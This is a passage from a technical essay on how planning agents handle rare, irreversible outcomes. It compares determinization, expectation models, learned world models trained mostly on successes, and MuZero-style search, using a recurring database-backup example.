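Σ p(x′) · (θ·x′) = θ · Σ p(x′)·x′ = θ · E[x′]

The left side averages the values of all possible next states, and the right side computes only the value of the mean next state. The value has to be linear in the features, but the features can be any function of the underlying state, including one a neural network has learned.

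This can be enough to protect the database in the earlier example. Suppose one feature is 1 if the data is gone and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the 7,200 minutes needed to rebuild the data. For a change without a backup, an accurate expectation model predicts 0.01 for this feature, which adds 72 minutes to the expected time, so the planner chooses the ten-minute backup. This is the right decision, even though the predicted state, in which the data is one per cent gone, can never occur.

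The model that predicts the features may still need to be nonlinear. In a two-state example, Wan and colleagues found that the best linear model gave the value function a weight of 0.953, although the correct weight was 8.89.

Their proof concerns estimating the value of a fixed policy. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, extended it to choosing actions and found that it works with state values but not with action values, which score each action in a state separately. A planner that uses action values looks for the best action in the next state, and the highest action value in the average next state can differ from the average of the highest action values across the possible next states.

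Their counterexample has an action that leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5, and in state 3 the rewards are swapped. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always earn 0, but the planner predicts −2.5 because both actions are worth that much in the mean of the two states. The maximum of the averages can never exceed the average of the maxima, so with this error the planner can only underestimate future reward. This pessimism, the opposite of FF-Replan's optimism, arises because the mean leaves out the agent's chance to react.

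Updating state values avoids the problem because the planner then needs only a single linear estimate of the next state's value. This result applies to planning one step ahead. Kudashkina and colleagues don't expect to use these models for longer simulations, because the mean next state may not correspond to any real observation and planning from it can be harmful.

A model that makes one prediction per action can sometimes work even without a linear value function. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that a deterministic model can predict values correctly in a random environment if the relevant functions are continuous and the model is flexible enough. The internal state it predicts need not match anything observable, so for the database it could predict a state whose value already includes the 72 minutes of expected loss. The agent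 would have to learn that value from data in which losses occur at the right rate, for example by training on real returns. *World Models* describes deterministic models as simpler to learn and efficient for simulating many steps, though it warns that their predictions are often overconfident.

### A cliff edge and a sensor nobody reads

Suppose a robot's next move will leave it 1 metre from a cliff edge on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The robot falls if the error towards the edge exceeds two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If a fall is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work, the move has an expected loss of about 230 minutes. A planner whose model predicts only the mean position leaves out this loss, because the mean position is on solid ground.

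The arguments from smoothness don't reveal the risk either. The value function is flat one metre from the edge, because moving a few centimetres there makes no difference to the robot's safety. The fourth-power result still holds in the limit of small noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the edge would be five standard deviations away, and the chance of falling would be about 3 in 10 million. Planning on the mean is therefore reasonable when the margin is large compared with the noise. An engineer can ensure this by requiring the robot to stay 2 metres from the edge, which reduces the risk to about 0.003% at the original noise level. But a planner that evaluates only the mean outcome gives a plan no credit for keeping that margin.

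A feature that is 1 when the robot is over the edge would also solve the problem. Its mean would be 0.023, and a linear value function could weigh it correctly.

In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) study agents that can't see the full state and act as if their best estimate were correct. They prove that such an agent performs close to optimally if its estimates are accurate and penalties change smoothly with the state. The second condition fails at a cliff, where the penalty jumps. Like the replanner in the Wumpus problem, this kind of agent also has no reason to look for information, and the paper notes that it never accepts a penalty to use a sensor. For the robot, the benefit of measuring the distance before moving might far outweigh the small penalty for doing so.

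The loss from not seeking information can keep growing even when nothing irreversible happens. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, analyse a system in which stronger actions produce clearer measurements. A controller that trusts its estimate acts weakly when it estimates that the state is near zero, so it learns little about whether the estimate is right. For some systems, this controller beats a plan fixed in advance that ignores all measurements by only a bounded amount, while a controller that occasionally probes for information beats the same plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the running time.

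### Retrying when failures are harmless

Another argument for simple planning relies on retrying and doesn't assume smooth or linear functions. Suppose each attempt at an action succeeds with probability p > 0, independently of the others, and a failure leaves everything as it was. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability one, after 1/p attempts on average. In the air-travel problem, where boarding succeeded one time in 20, the agent would need 20 attempts on average and have a 95% chance of boarding within about 60.

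The argument extends to longer tasks in which failures change the state but never create a dead end. If the agent always has at least probability q > 0 of reaching the goal within the next H steps, its chance of missing the goal in n stretches of H steps is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Such a q exists in any finite problem without dead ends, as long as the planner always follows a plan that could work. This explains why FF-Replan could win competitions in which most failures were repairable.

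With the right costs, the plan can even be the cheapest possible. Let an attempt cost c and lead to a next state with value V′ if it succeeds. The expected cost V from the current state then satisfies

V = c + p·V′ + (1 − p)·V, so V = c/p + V′

Retrying an action that costs c and works with probability p has an expected cost of c/p, so a planner can treat it as a certain action with that cost. If every action either works or changes nothing, an ordinary shortest-path program that uses c/p as the cost of each step finds the best policy. A program that uses only c can choose a much slower route. For example, it would choose a door that takes one minute per attempt and opens one time in 20 over a six-minute detour, although the door takes 20 minutes on average. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) similarly concludes that determinization (replacing uncertain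 actions with certain ones) is "not intrinsically lossy" and that the loss comes from using the expected cost of one step.

Retrying can still take a long time. A task that needs ten successes, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, takes 20 attempts on average if finished steps stay finished, but 2,046 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If there were a deadline, a delay that long would leave the agent unable to finish the task.

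Retrying also helps only if each new attempt has a new chance of success. Suppose two tools each work on half of all first calls. The first fails because of random timeouts, while the second always works for users with the right permission and never for anyone else. Allowing ten attempts means the first tool will almost always work at least once, but the second tool's success rate stays at 50%. An agent that repeats the same call needs some way to tell these cases apart.

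### What it costs to consider every outcome

The alternatives to simple planning require a lot of computation. Finding the best policy when an agent can't see the full state is PSPACE-hard, which means no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that finding an approximately optimal policy is also PSPACE-hard.

Language-model agents need more model calls to plan for several outcomes of each action. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that calls a language model throughout its search to propose actions, predict their results and estimate values. The paper warns that this may be too slow where decisions must be fast. An agent that considers four actions at each of three steps has 85 points to examine, or 1,885 if it also considers three outcomes for each action. When surprises are rare, an agent can avoid most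 of this work by planning on the expected outcome and replanning if something else happens.

Simple methods are also easier to tune. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) notes that a controller that always plans with its current best model has fewer parameters to set and needs less computation. However, the designer can no longer change the planning model separately to get better behaviour. FF-Replan is also limited, because its plans don't improve with more computing time, as *POrTAL* points out.

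The most direct recent test of planning on the mean comes from Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*. GurobiPlan replaces random quantities with their means, solves the resulting deterministic problem and replans after every action. They compared it with PROST, a competition winner that searches through possible outcomes, on 12 kinds of problem from the 2011 and 2014 competitions. A score of 0 means no better than acting randomly or doing nothing, and 1 means the best result any tested planner achieved. With five seconds per decision, the scores on seven of the 12 were:

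| Problem | GurobiPlan (means) | PROST (searches outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing university courses | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Cooperative reconnaissance | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Teaching skills | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Elevators | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Crossing traffic | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Triangle tyre world | 0.36 | 0.99 |

On the first four problems, planning on the mean did better than PROST or came fairly close. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that GurobiPlan did well at choosing courses because the task requires working backwards from a goal through chains of prerequisites. The large losses came in crossing traffic, navigation and tyre world, all of which contain dead ends.

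The two programs differ in more than how they treat chance, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using means. GurobiPlan also scored zero on three of seven problems from the 2023 competition that involve continuous quantities, including mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. According to the study, these poor results came mainly from rough approximations of nonlinear functions and difficulty planning far enough ahead. On the reservoir problem, which is close to linear, GurobiPlan matched the best score.

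## The case that the agent's model is at fault, not its planning

PROST and GurobiPlan both read the true probabilities from the problem description, so PROST could weigh the dead ends in crossing traffic. But a model learned from data may contain no dead ends. The third answer is that agents overlook rare, irreversible results because their models lack them, so even a planner that weighed every outcome in the model perfectly would make the same mistakes.

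In the database example, a planner that averages over outcomes expects the change to take 15 minutes with a backup and 5 + p·L minutes without one, where p is the chance of losing the data according to the agent's model. If L is 7,200 minutes, the planner chooses the backup only when p is above about 0.14%. The true risk is 1%, so even a flawless planner will skip the backup if the model's estimate is eight times too low. If the model learned only from logs of changes that worked, p may be 0, and then none of the futures the planner samples will include the loss.

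This claim can be tested by replacing the model and the planner separately. If the model is at fault, the agent should stop overlooking rare, irreversible results when it has a correct model and its old planner, but should still overlook them when it has a better planner and its old model. An agent can also have both faults, and correcting its model wouldn't help if its planner still considers only the most likely outcome.

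### Three reasons for skipping a backup

Suppose an agent changes the database without a backup and destroys the data. The log of its commands would look the same in each of these cases:

| What went wrong | In the database example | Would weighing every outcome in the agent's model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner dropped a known outcome | The model gave a 1% chance of loss, but the planner used only the likeliest result | Yes |
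| The model never represented the outcome | The model gave no chance of loss | No |
| The agent was mistaken about the current state | The agent assumed that last night's backup existed, but the backup job had failed | Only if the agent had allowed for doubt about the backup |

Determinization drops a known outcome, and so does a planner that picks the lucky result from a correct model. An agent that is wrong about the current state, however, may know exactly what its command can do. If last night's backup existed and took an hour to restore, the agent would be right to skip making a new copy. If it had allowed a one in seven chance that the old backup was missing, averaging over the outcomes would have favoured making one.

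Some cases fall between these causes. For example, a network that can output only one next state may learn the usual result or an average, even if its training data contain losses at the right rate. This error is closer to determinization than to ignorance of the losses.

### How training on successes makes a model optimistic

The best evidence that learned models lack bad outcomes comes from robotics. People record robot demonstrations to teach robots a task, so they mostly keep the attempts that worked. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing datasets as heavily biased towards successes, with few failures or off-target movements. A world model trained on these datasets learns to predict video of what happens after a robot's commands, mostly from examples in which the robot succeeds.

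Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the result optimism bias. They define it as the probability that the predicted video shows success when the actions would really fail. Their explanation splits the prediction into two factors:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a)

Here o is the first image, a is the sequence of actions, and v is the predicted video. The first factor depends only on the scene. If nearly every training video that starts with a gripper above a cup ends with the cup in the gripper, this factor strongly favours that ending. The second factor carries the effect of the actions, and it may be too weak to outweigh the first. Yang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure the two factors separately.

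*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a short proof to show why training may not correct the bias. Suppose each situation x in the data appears with only one action, π(x). Then for any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If every recorded attempt succeeded, a predictor that always forecasts success fits perfectly.

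Adding a failed action from the same situation changes this, because a predictor that ignores actions must then give the success and the failure the same probability. Its best choice is one half, which gives a standard logistic loss of 2·ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that tells the actions apart can bring that loss close to zero.

The proof shows that a model could ignore actions, but a real network may still learn about failure from related situations. The model in *WMPO* (2025) correctly predicts that a misaligned square won't fit over a stick. It misses a subtler case in which the square gets stuck partway, though the paper calls such misses relatively rare.

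Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, which preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of failures. Further training on successful demonstrations from one type of robot raised DreamDojo-2B's task completion score from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%. A 14-billion-parameter version of the original model preserved only 12.8%. So neither greater size nor further training on successful demonstrations reliably made the models better at predicting failure.

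These scores are rough. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 40 videos per model, and they come from automated judges that agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered actions would fail and did not run them.

### Altering an action and checking the result

Xu and colleagues did run their altered commands. They took successful demonstrations, divided each into phases such as grasping and carrying, and changed the commands from some point onwards. They used the same six kinds of change as MiraBench: overshooting the approach, slipping while carrying, oscillating at contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early and tilting the wrist. They applied each at several levels of severity. The commands before the change stayed the same, so a successful attempt and a failed one could start identically. They then ran each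 altered sequence from the original starting position, in simulation or on a real arm, and recorded whether the task succeeded.

This check was necessary because many altered sequences still succeeded. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences held back for testing did so, and the most severe carrying slips caused failure in only 5 of 56 cases. If MiraBench's robots also often succeed despite altered actions, some of the predictions it counts as optimistic were correct. On the real arm, however, all ten of the most severe carrying slips caused failure, so the number of correct predictions miscounted as optimistic probably depends on the robot and the task.

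The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. For each pair of a successful action sequence a⁺ and a failing one a⁻ from the same situation x, the value gap is

Δ = average of [ V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻) ]

Optimism is the share of verified failures with a value above 0.5. The study also reports AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

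Their method, CureWM, trains the released model further on the original data plus 242 verified failures and 580 altered sequences that still succeeded. It leaves the network's design and training objective unchanged. The comparison model received the same number of training steps on the original data alone. The results on LIBERO-Goal, with optimism measured on 484 verified failures, were these:

| | Released model | More training on original data | CureWM |
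|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 79.1% | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Value gap | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| AUROC | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Successes wrongly predicted to fail | 30.5% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Robot's task success | 98.4% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

The released model gave successful and failing actions almost identical values, averaging 0.603 and 0.601. Xu and colleagues call such a model failure-insensitive, which is a different fault from optimism. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, the same model was pessimistic. It predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for nearly all the successes, so it still did not separate good actions from bad ones. CureWM did not fix this, and AUROC on those tasks stayed near 0.49.

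The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs. The other three ranged from 37.6% to 43.0%, and all four averaged 38%. False alarms also increased unevenly. For tilted wrists, the model wrongly predicted failure for 68% of successes, up from 35%, so part of the lower optimism there came from predicting failure more often regardless of the actual outcome.

The released model's original training data included 300 failed attempts but lacked failures that began in the same situation as a success. Xu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training one model on 140 new failures of the robot's own control program and another on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations, which began like the successful ones. Both models trained on the same successful examples. The value gap was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. The two sets also contained different kinds of failure,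 so the shared beginnings may not explain the whole difference.

Familiarity with the demonstrations seems to have contributed too. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations missing from the original training data. The comparison model's optimism was 28% on those, which implies about 86% on the rest. A model that has memorized how a demonstration ends might well predict that ending whatever the robot does. But the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations, too few to separate the effect of familiarity from differences between the tasks.

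The researchers used a video model called Ctrl-World with a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup. They counted a prediction as success-like if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. After training on successful demonstrations from the scene, the model made success-like predictions for 65 of 71 verified failures. In two later tests on demonstrations held back from training, the comparison model made such predictions for 27 of 30 failures, and CureWM for 10 of 30.

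Three people watched the predicted videos for 15 failing sequences. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of the videos from the model before repair showed success, while the image measure had counted 13. They judged that none of CureWM's videos showed success, while the image measure had counted 6. The repair therefore did reduce optimism, though the image measure exaggerates how much remains. Repairing the model on the cup task did not improve its predictions when the robot had to pick up a cube.

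All these failures follow from a changed command. When a robot drops the cup because it opened its gripper too early, a good deterministic model could have predicted the drop. The experiments therefore test whether a model can predict what a command does more than whether it can predict rare chance events. To learn that a command destroys a database once in a hundred runs, a model would need many runs of the same command from similar states, but CureWM's data consist mainly of different commands. A model trained on these data might learn that a bad command fails and still assign no chance of failure to a command that usually works.

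### Predictions that barely beat a still image

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, compared five pretrained robot models with a method that predicts no movement by copying the first image. They measured the error in an object's predicted position when a simulated gripper held it, pushed it, tilted it or let it slip. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the still image's, and two models had larger errors than the still image.

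They then made about 62,000 simulated recordings by shifting, rotating or mistiming grasps, and trained three of the models on a subset with nearly half its clips from failed attempts. With extra training signals for the areas where objects touch, Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 28.2%, and by 35.0% on objects missing from the new training data. DreamDojo's error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, so the training didn't help every model.

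A shortage of failures in the training data can explain only part of these results. Before the new training, Cosmos3 Nano did poorly on both kinds of clip, with an error of 9.44 on those related to failures and 8.67 on the others, a difference of about 9%. The new training reduced the error by about 21% on the failure clips and 37% on the rest. Much of the improvement may have come from adapting to the simulated scenes and learning how objects move when a robot touches them.

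### What language models miss

Language models show a different pattern when they predict the results of actions. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the history of an interaction, such as a series of database commands, and asked them what the system would return after the next action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.57% of 1,632 items. The models averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it changed things beyond those it named.

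Side effects of this kind can easily cause data loss. Deleting a customer's record, for example, may also delete every order linked to it. But nearly all the side-effect items also required the model to use an event from more than 40 turns earlier, so the low score reflects poor memory as well as a poor grasp of consequences. On the items that tested both, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.5%, compared with a median of 2.2% for the other models. Saban and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the scores of four Claude models.

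The same benchmark offers little support for a general optimism bias in language models. The models predicted the result correctly 53% of the time when the system returned an error or blocked the action, and 16% of the time when the action succeeded. Among items built in the same ways, the gap was less than 5 percentage points. But almost all the error items were short queries that changed nothing, so they don't show how well a model predicts an irreversible failure.

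*ScratchWorld* (2026), which tests whether models can work out the consequences of running programs, also found omissions. In one test, half the cases contained an event that triggered other effects, but the models flagged such an event in only 1.4% of cases. Of the 12 events they flagged, 10 were real. A planner that relied on such a model would get few false warnings but would miss almost all of these events.

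Optimistic predictions do occur. In one case from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, an agent in a simulated household tried to take a soap bottle from a bin. The model predicted that the agent would pick it up, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." The system had retrieved a memory of the agent taking another bottle from a shelf, and the paper attributes the error to the model generalizing from that success. This resembles training on successes, except that the successes are a few examples in the prompt rather than a dataset.

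In a second case, the model predicted that a wire would connect two parts of a circuit, but the simulator rejected the command. Three of the five retrieved memories were of rejected commands, so a shortage of failures can't fully explain the wrong prediction. These two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. Both mistakes were harmless because the failed actions changed nothing.

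### Losing track of the current state

An agent can also predict an action's effects correctly but apply the prediction to the wrong situation. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied this by having language-model agents write down the state of a simulated world after every step. The tasks involved moving objects, finding a way through locked rooms, and calling tools in the right order. The simulators contained no randomness, so Song and Cai could compare each written state with the true one.

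In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the level of difficulty where success dropped sharply, depending on the task and model, the agent's written record of the world became unreliable before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of failed runs in this range. The record agreed with the true state by 79% to 88% three steps before the invalid action, but by only 37% to 46% at the time of the action.

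The order of events suggests that the faulty record caused the bad actions, though growing difficulty could have caused both. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are small models by current standards. Song and Cai also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B and found that the drop came at a different level of difficulty for each. An invalid action in these simulators is also less serious than a valid one that destroys something. But an agent that has lost track of which files it has already copied could delete the only remaining version with a valid command, and calculating the command's random effects would not reveal the danger.

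### Whether a better model makes a better agent

If faulty models were the main problem, better predictions should lead to better results, but so far the gains have been small. CureWM's success rate averaged 96.55% across four sets of simulated tasks, against 96.80% for the comparison model. Choosing among several candidate actions by predicted value also gave no statistically established benefit, though the released model already succeeded 98.65% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

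The repair made results worse in a simulated kitchen. After 5,000 steps of training on data that included failed grasps, the value gap rose from 0.017 to 0.067, and the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Cosmos Policy uses one network both to predict results and to choose actions, so the failed examples may have taught it some of the failed movements. When Xu and colleagues stopped the network from learning to produce those movements, the robot opened the drawer in only 20 of 30 attempts, but the value gap fell to 0.031.

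Language-model agents give similar results. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained some agents to predict the correct next observation and others to predict a mismatched one. Mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but first-attempt success differed by at most 2.75%. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, clearing the model's memory before each run cut exact predictions in a simulated science laboratory from 52% to 21%. Clearing it before each task lowered the agents' success there by only about one percentage point.

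In that last comparison, agents had five attempts at each task. According to the paper, a wrong forecast reduces success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the real result. An agent that can start again can correct most forecasting errors, so these experiments provide little evidence of how much a wrong forecast reduces success when the first mistake can't be undone.

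The same paper comes closest to the direct test, which is to give an agent a correct model and leave its planner unchanged. In its experiment, one agent was given no predictions, unreliable predictions or perfect ones, and its choices were compared with a teacher's. Perfect predictions improved the agent's choices, while unreliable ones made them worse than they were with no predictions. However, each action in that environment had only one possible result, so the agent never had to decide what to do about a loss that occurs once in a hundred runs.

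## Whether planners with learned models weigh all outcomes or pick one

A planner can account for a rare loss during its search by following each possible outcome and weighting it by its probability. It can also rely on a value function, which averages over the outcomes seen in training. FF-Replan did neither. Most planners with learned models do at least one, though how well this protects them depends on the design. The planners closest to repeating FF-Replan's mistake start from a good result and infer which actions might have produced it. They can choose a bad gamble even with a perfect model and unlimited data.

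### How MuZero searches with one predicted state

MuZero looks at first like single-outcome determinization. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that reached superhuman strength at three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, all without knowing the rules. It chooses each move as follows:

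1. Encode. A network turns the observations so far, such as the board or the screen, into an internal state.
2. Select. The search moves down a tree of possible actions. It favours actions with high estimated values, and actions that a learned policy rates as likely.
3. Expand. At an action it has not yet tried, a second network, the dynamics function, predicts the reward and one next internal state.
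4. Evaluate. A third network estimates the value of that state and suggests what to do there.
5. Back up. The search adds the new value to the running average of every action on the path.
6. Act. After 800 such rounds in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

MuZero's dynamics function always returns the same next state for a given state and action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work. If MuZero had to change the database from the earlier example, its search tree would have one branch for making the change without a backup, and that branch would not split into one future where the data survives and another where it is lost.

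However, MuZero's predicted state means something different from FF-Replan's. FF-Replan predicts a specific situation, such as a disk with only the junk removed. MuZero's internal state need not match any real situation, because training only requires the predicted rewards, values and policies to come out right. In board games, the training target for the value is the final result. In Atari, it is

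z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the real rewards over the next n steps, γ is a discount factor, and ν is the value that the search estimated at the end of them.

These targets come from what actually followed each action, so the best prediction after a single action is an average over its outcomes. This average is 77 minutes for the change without a backup and 15 minutes with one. MuZero would therefore make the backup, even though its model predicts only one next state. That state would represent the average outcome, much as an expectation model's prediction does when values are linear.

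This protection requires enough losses in the training data. After 100 recorded changes without a backup, there is a 37% chance that none destroyed anything, and the agent would then learn that skipping the backup takes 5 minutes. Even when the records contain a loss, the average is noisy. Its standard error is about 72 minutes after 100 changes, which is more than the 62 minutes that making the backup saves on average, and it falls to about 7 minutes only after 10,000. The Atari target may also be too optimistic if nobody discovers the loss within n steps, because it then depends on the search's own estimate ν.

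MuZero's best-known results don't show whether it handles rare losses well. Chess, shogi and Go have no chance events, and the supplement to the journal version of *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* describes the default Atari games as deterministic. In Atari, the trained program played well with a single simulation per move, when it followed only its learned policy, and extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. If it avoided risky moves there, that was probably due more to training than to search during play.

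*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded MuZero's predicted states into pictures of the board and found that they were not always accurate, although the program still played at a superhuman level. In the board game Gomoku, the search tree included positions beyond the end of the game, which became more common as the end approached and as the search grew larger. A planner that searches past a final loss relies on predictions about situations that never occur.

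### A teddy bear or a grizzly

MuZero can value the first action correctly but misjudge longer plans. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues explain why in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a small problem called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with a 50% chance. It can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6.

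The best visitor hugs only teddy bears and earns 0.5 on average, so staying at home is better. But suppose that the agent learns a model that predicts reward from its actions alone, without the bear as an input. Its past records come from an agent that mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. The model then gives these values:

| Plan | True average reward | Reward predicted from the records |
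|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visit, then hug whatever appears | 0.25 | Close to 1 |
| Visit, then run whatever appears | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Visit, then hug only a teddy bear | 0.5 | Not a fixed sequence of actions |

The model has learned that visits ending in a hug went well. This is true of the records, because the hug usually meant that the bear was a teddy. If the recorded agent chose correctly with probability q, then a share q of its hugs went to teddy bears, and the model predicts a reward of

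q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−0.5)

for "visit, then hug". This gives 0.25 for an agent that chose at random, 0.85 for one that was right 90% of the time, and 0.985 for one that was right 99% of the time. The better the agent becomes, the more its model overestimates the plan. Rezende and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 500 randomly generated policies, for which they computed the models exactly. The error therefore doesn't come from a shortage of data.

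The same thing can happen with a database. Suppose engineers always check the data after changing its structure. If the data is intact, they move the users to the new version, and if it is gone, they start a recovery. In their records, "change without a backup, then move the users" has never gone wrong. A model given only the commands would estimate this two-step plan at about 5 minutes plus the time for the move, even if it correctly estimated the first command alone at 77 minutes. An agent using such a model can plan as if no data will be lost, even though its training records include losses at the right rate.

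The cause is a missing input, so the repair is to supply it. The obvious input is the next observation, but predicting whole images is slow. Rezende and colleagues instead have the model predict a smaller clue, the action that the agent will intend to take once it has seen the bear. If z is that intention, the value of a plan becomes

Σ over z of p(z | visit) · Σ over a of ψ(a | visit, z) · V(visit, z, a)

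where ψ is the policy under consideration. In the forest, the agent intends to hug half the time and to run half the time. Following those intentions earns 1 and 0, so the visit is worth 0.5 and the agent stays at home. For the model to learn what other choices would do, the recorded agent must sometimes act against its intentions at random.

Rezende and colleagues tested both kinds of model with expectimax, a search that takes the best value where the agent chooses and the probability-weighted average where the outcome is random. The model with the extra input solved the problem, but the model without it led the agent astray at search depths of three or more, when the search looked past the first action to the hug. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, the agent also earned visibly less reward using the model without the extra input.

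### Why MuZero did better than the theory predicted

MuZero also lacks this input but did "surprisingly well" in these random environments, according to an appendix. For the bear problem, the researchers raised the chance of a teddy to 55%, which made hugging the more common response while staying at home remained best. They then examined the search trees and found several features that limited the damage.

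For rare losses, the most important protection is the value of the first action, which is correct and so makes the search less likely to open the forest branch at all. The learned policy also helps, because the search explores the overvalued hug less if hugging is not the most common response. This is why MuZero had less trouble when teddy bears were in the minority. The search also averages the values of all the states it reaches, so the correct estimate keeps a substantial weight until many simulations have gone deeper. If every simulation passed through the forest, that estimate would make up half the average after two simulations and a fiftieth after 50.

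Adding branches for chance events also helped, even with the faulty model, which made no use of what the branches represented. The extra branches kept the search shallow, so it relied more on the correct value near the top. All these protections weaken as the search goes deeper, so an agent given more search time might become more likely to enter the forest. FF-Replan differs in that its omissions stay the same however long it searches.

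Chess is a harder test of the same fault. MuZero normally enters both players' moves into its model and searches for the opponent's best reply. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) tested a single-player version that treats the opponent as an unknown part of the environment. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that this version's performance collapsed. The bear problem suggests a reason. A player captures a piece mostly when the opponent has left it undefended, so a model that is given only the player's own moves will associate the capture with a careless opponent.

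### Branches for chance events

Stochastic MuZero adds chance outcomes to the search. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* that deterministic models limited earlier versions of MuZero in environments with chance or hidden information. Their method splits each step in two. The agent's action first leads with certainty to an afterstate, the situation before chance intervenes. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance event then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

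Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, lists the model's five functions. MuZero's encoding and evaluation functions remain, and there are three for moving forward:

as = φ(s, a)
σ, Q = ψ(as)
s′, r = g(as, c)

The first finds the afterstate, the second predicts the probabilities σ of the chance events and a value Q for the afterstate, and the third finds the next state and reward for a particular event c. During training, another network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what happened next, and the model learns how likely each code is, so nobody has to list the events in advance.

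For the database, a correct model of this kind would have one code for "data kept", with a probability of 99%, and another for "data lost", with 1%. It could also treat hidden facts as chance outcomes. If the agent doesn't know whether last night's backup worked, the model could have one code for each possibility.

The learned codes closely match the randomness in each game. Schrittwieser's 2022 blog post of the same title reports that the model learned one outcome per move in Go, which has no randomness, and 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

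The clearest comparison with MuZero comes from 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and the game adds a random tile after each move. The new tile is a 2 nine times out of ten and a 4 otherwise, and the game ends when no move is possible. HyperAI's leaderboard *2048 On 2048* lists rounded average scores of 300,000 for MuZero and 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero. A version of AlphaZero that used the game's real rules also scored 500,000, so Stochastic MuZero seems to have lost little or nothing by learning the chance events from experience.

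Schrittwieser's post reports that Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, an established backgammon program, with a much smaller search. GNUbg Grandmaster examines several million positions per move. In a summary of the research for a news site, He (2022) writes that Stochastic MuZero significantly outperforms MuZero in random environments.

These games show the value of modelling chance, but not specifically of modelling rare disasters. Both games involve randomness on every turn. In backgammon, the least likely rolls are the doubles, each with a 1 in 36 chance. In 2048, when 14 cells are empty, the chance of a 4 appearing in a particular one is 0.7%. That is closer to the probability of the database loss, but few such tiles end the game. MuZero's lower score may come mostly from mispredicting ordinary tiles.

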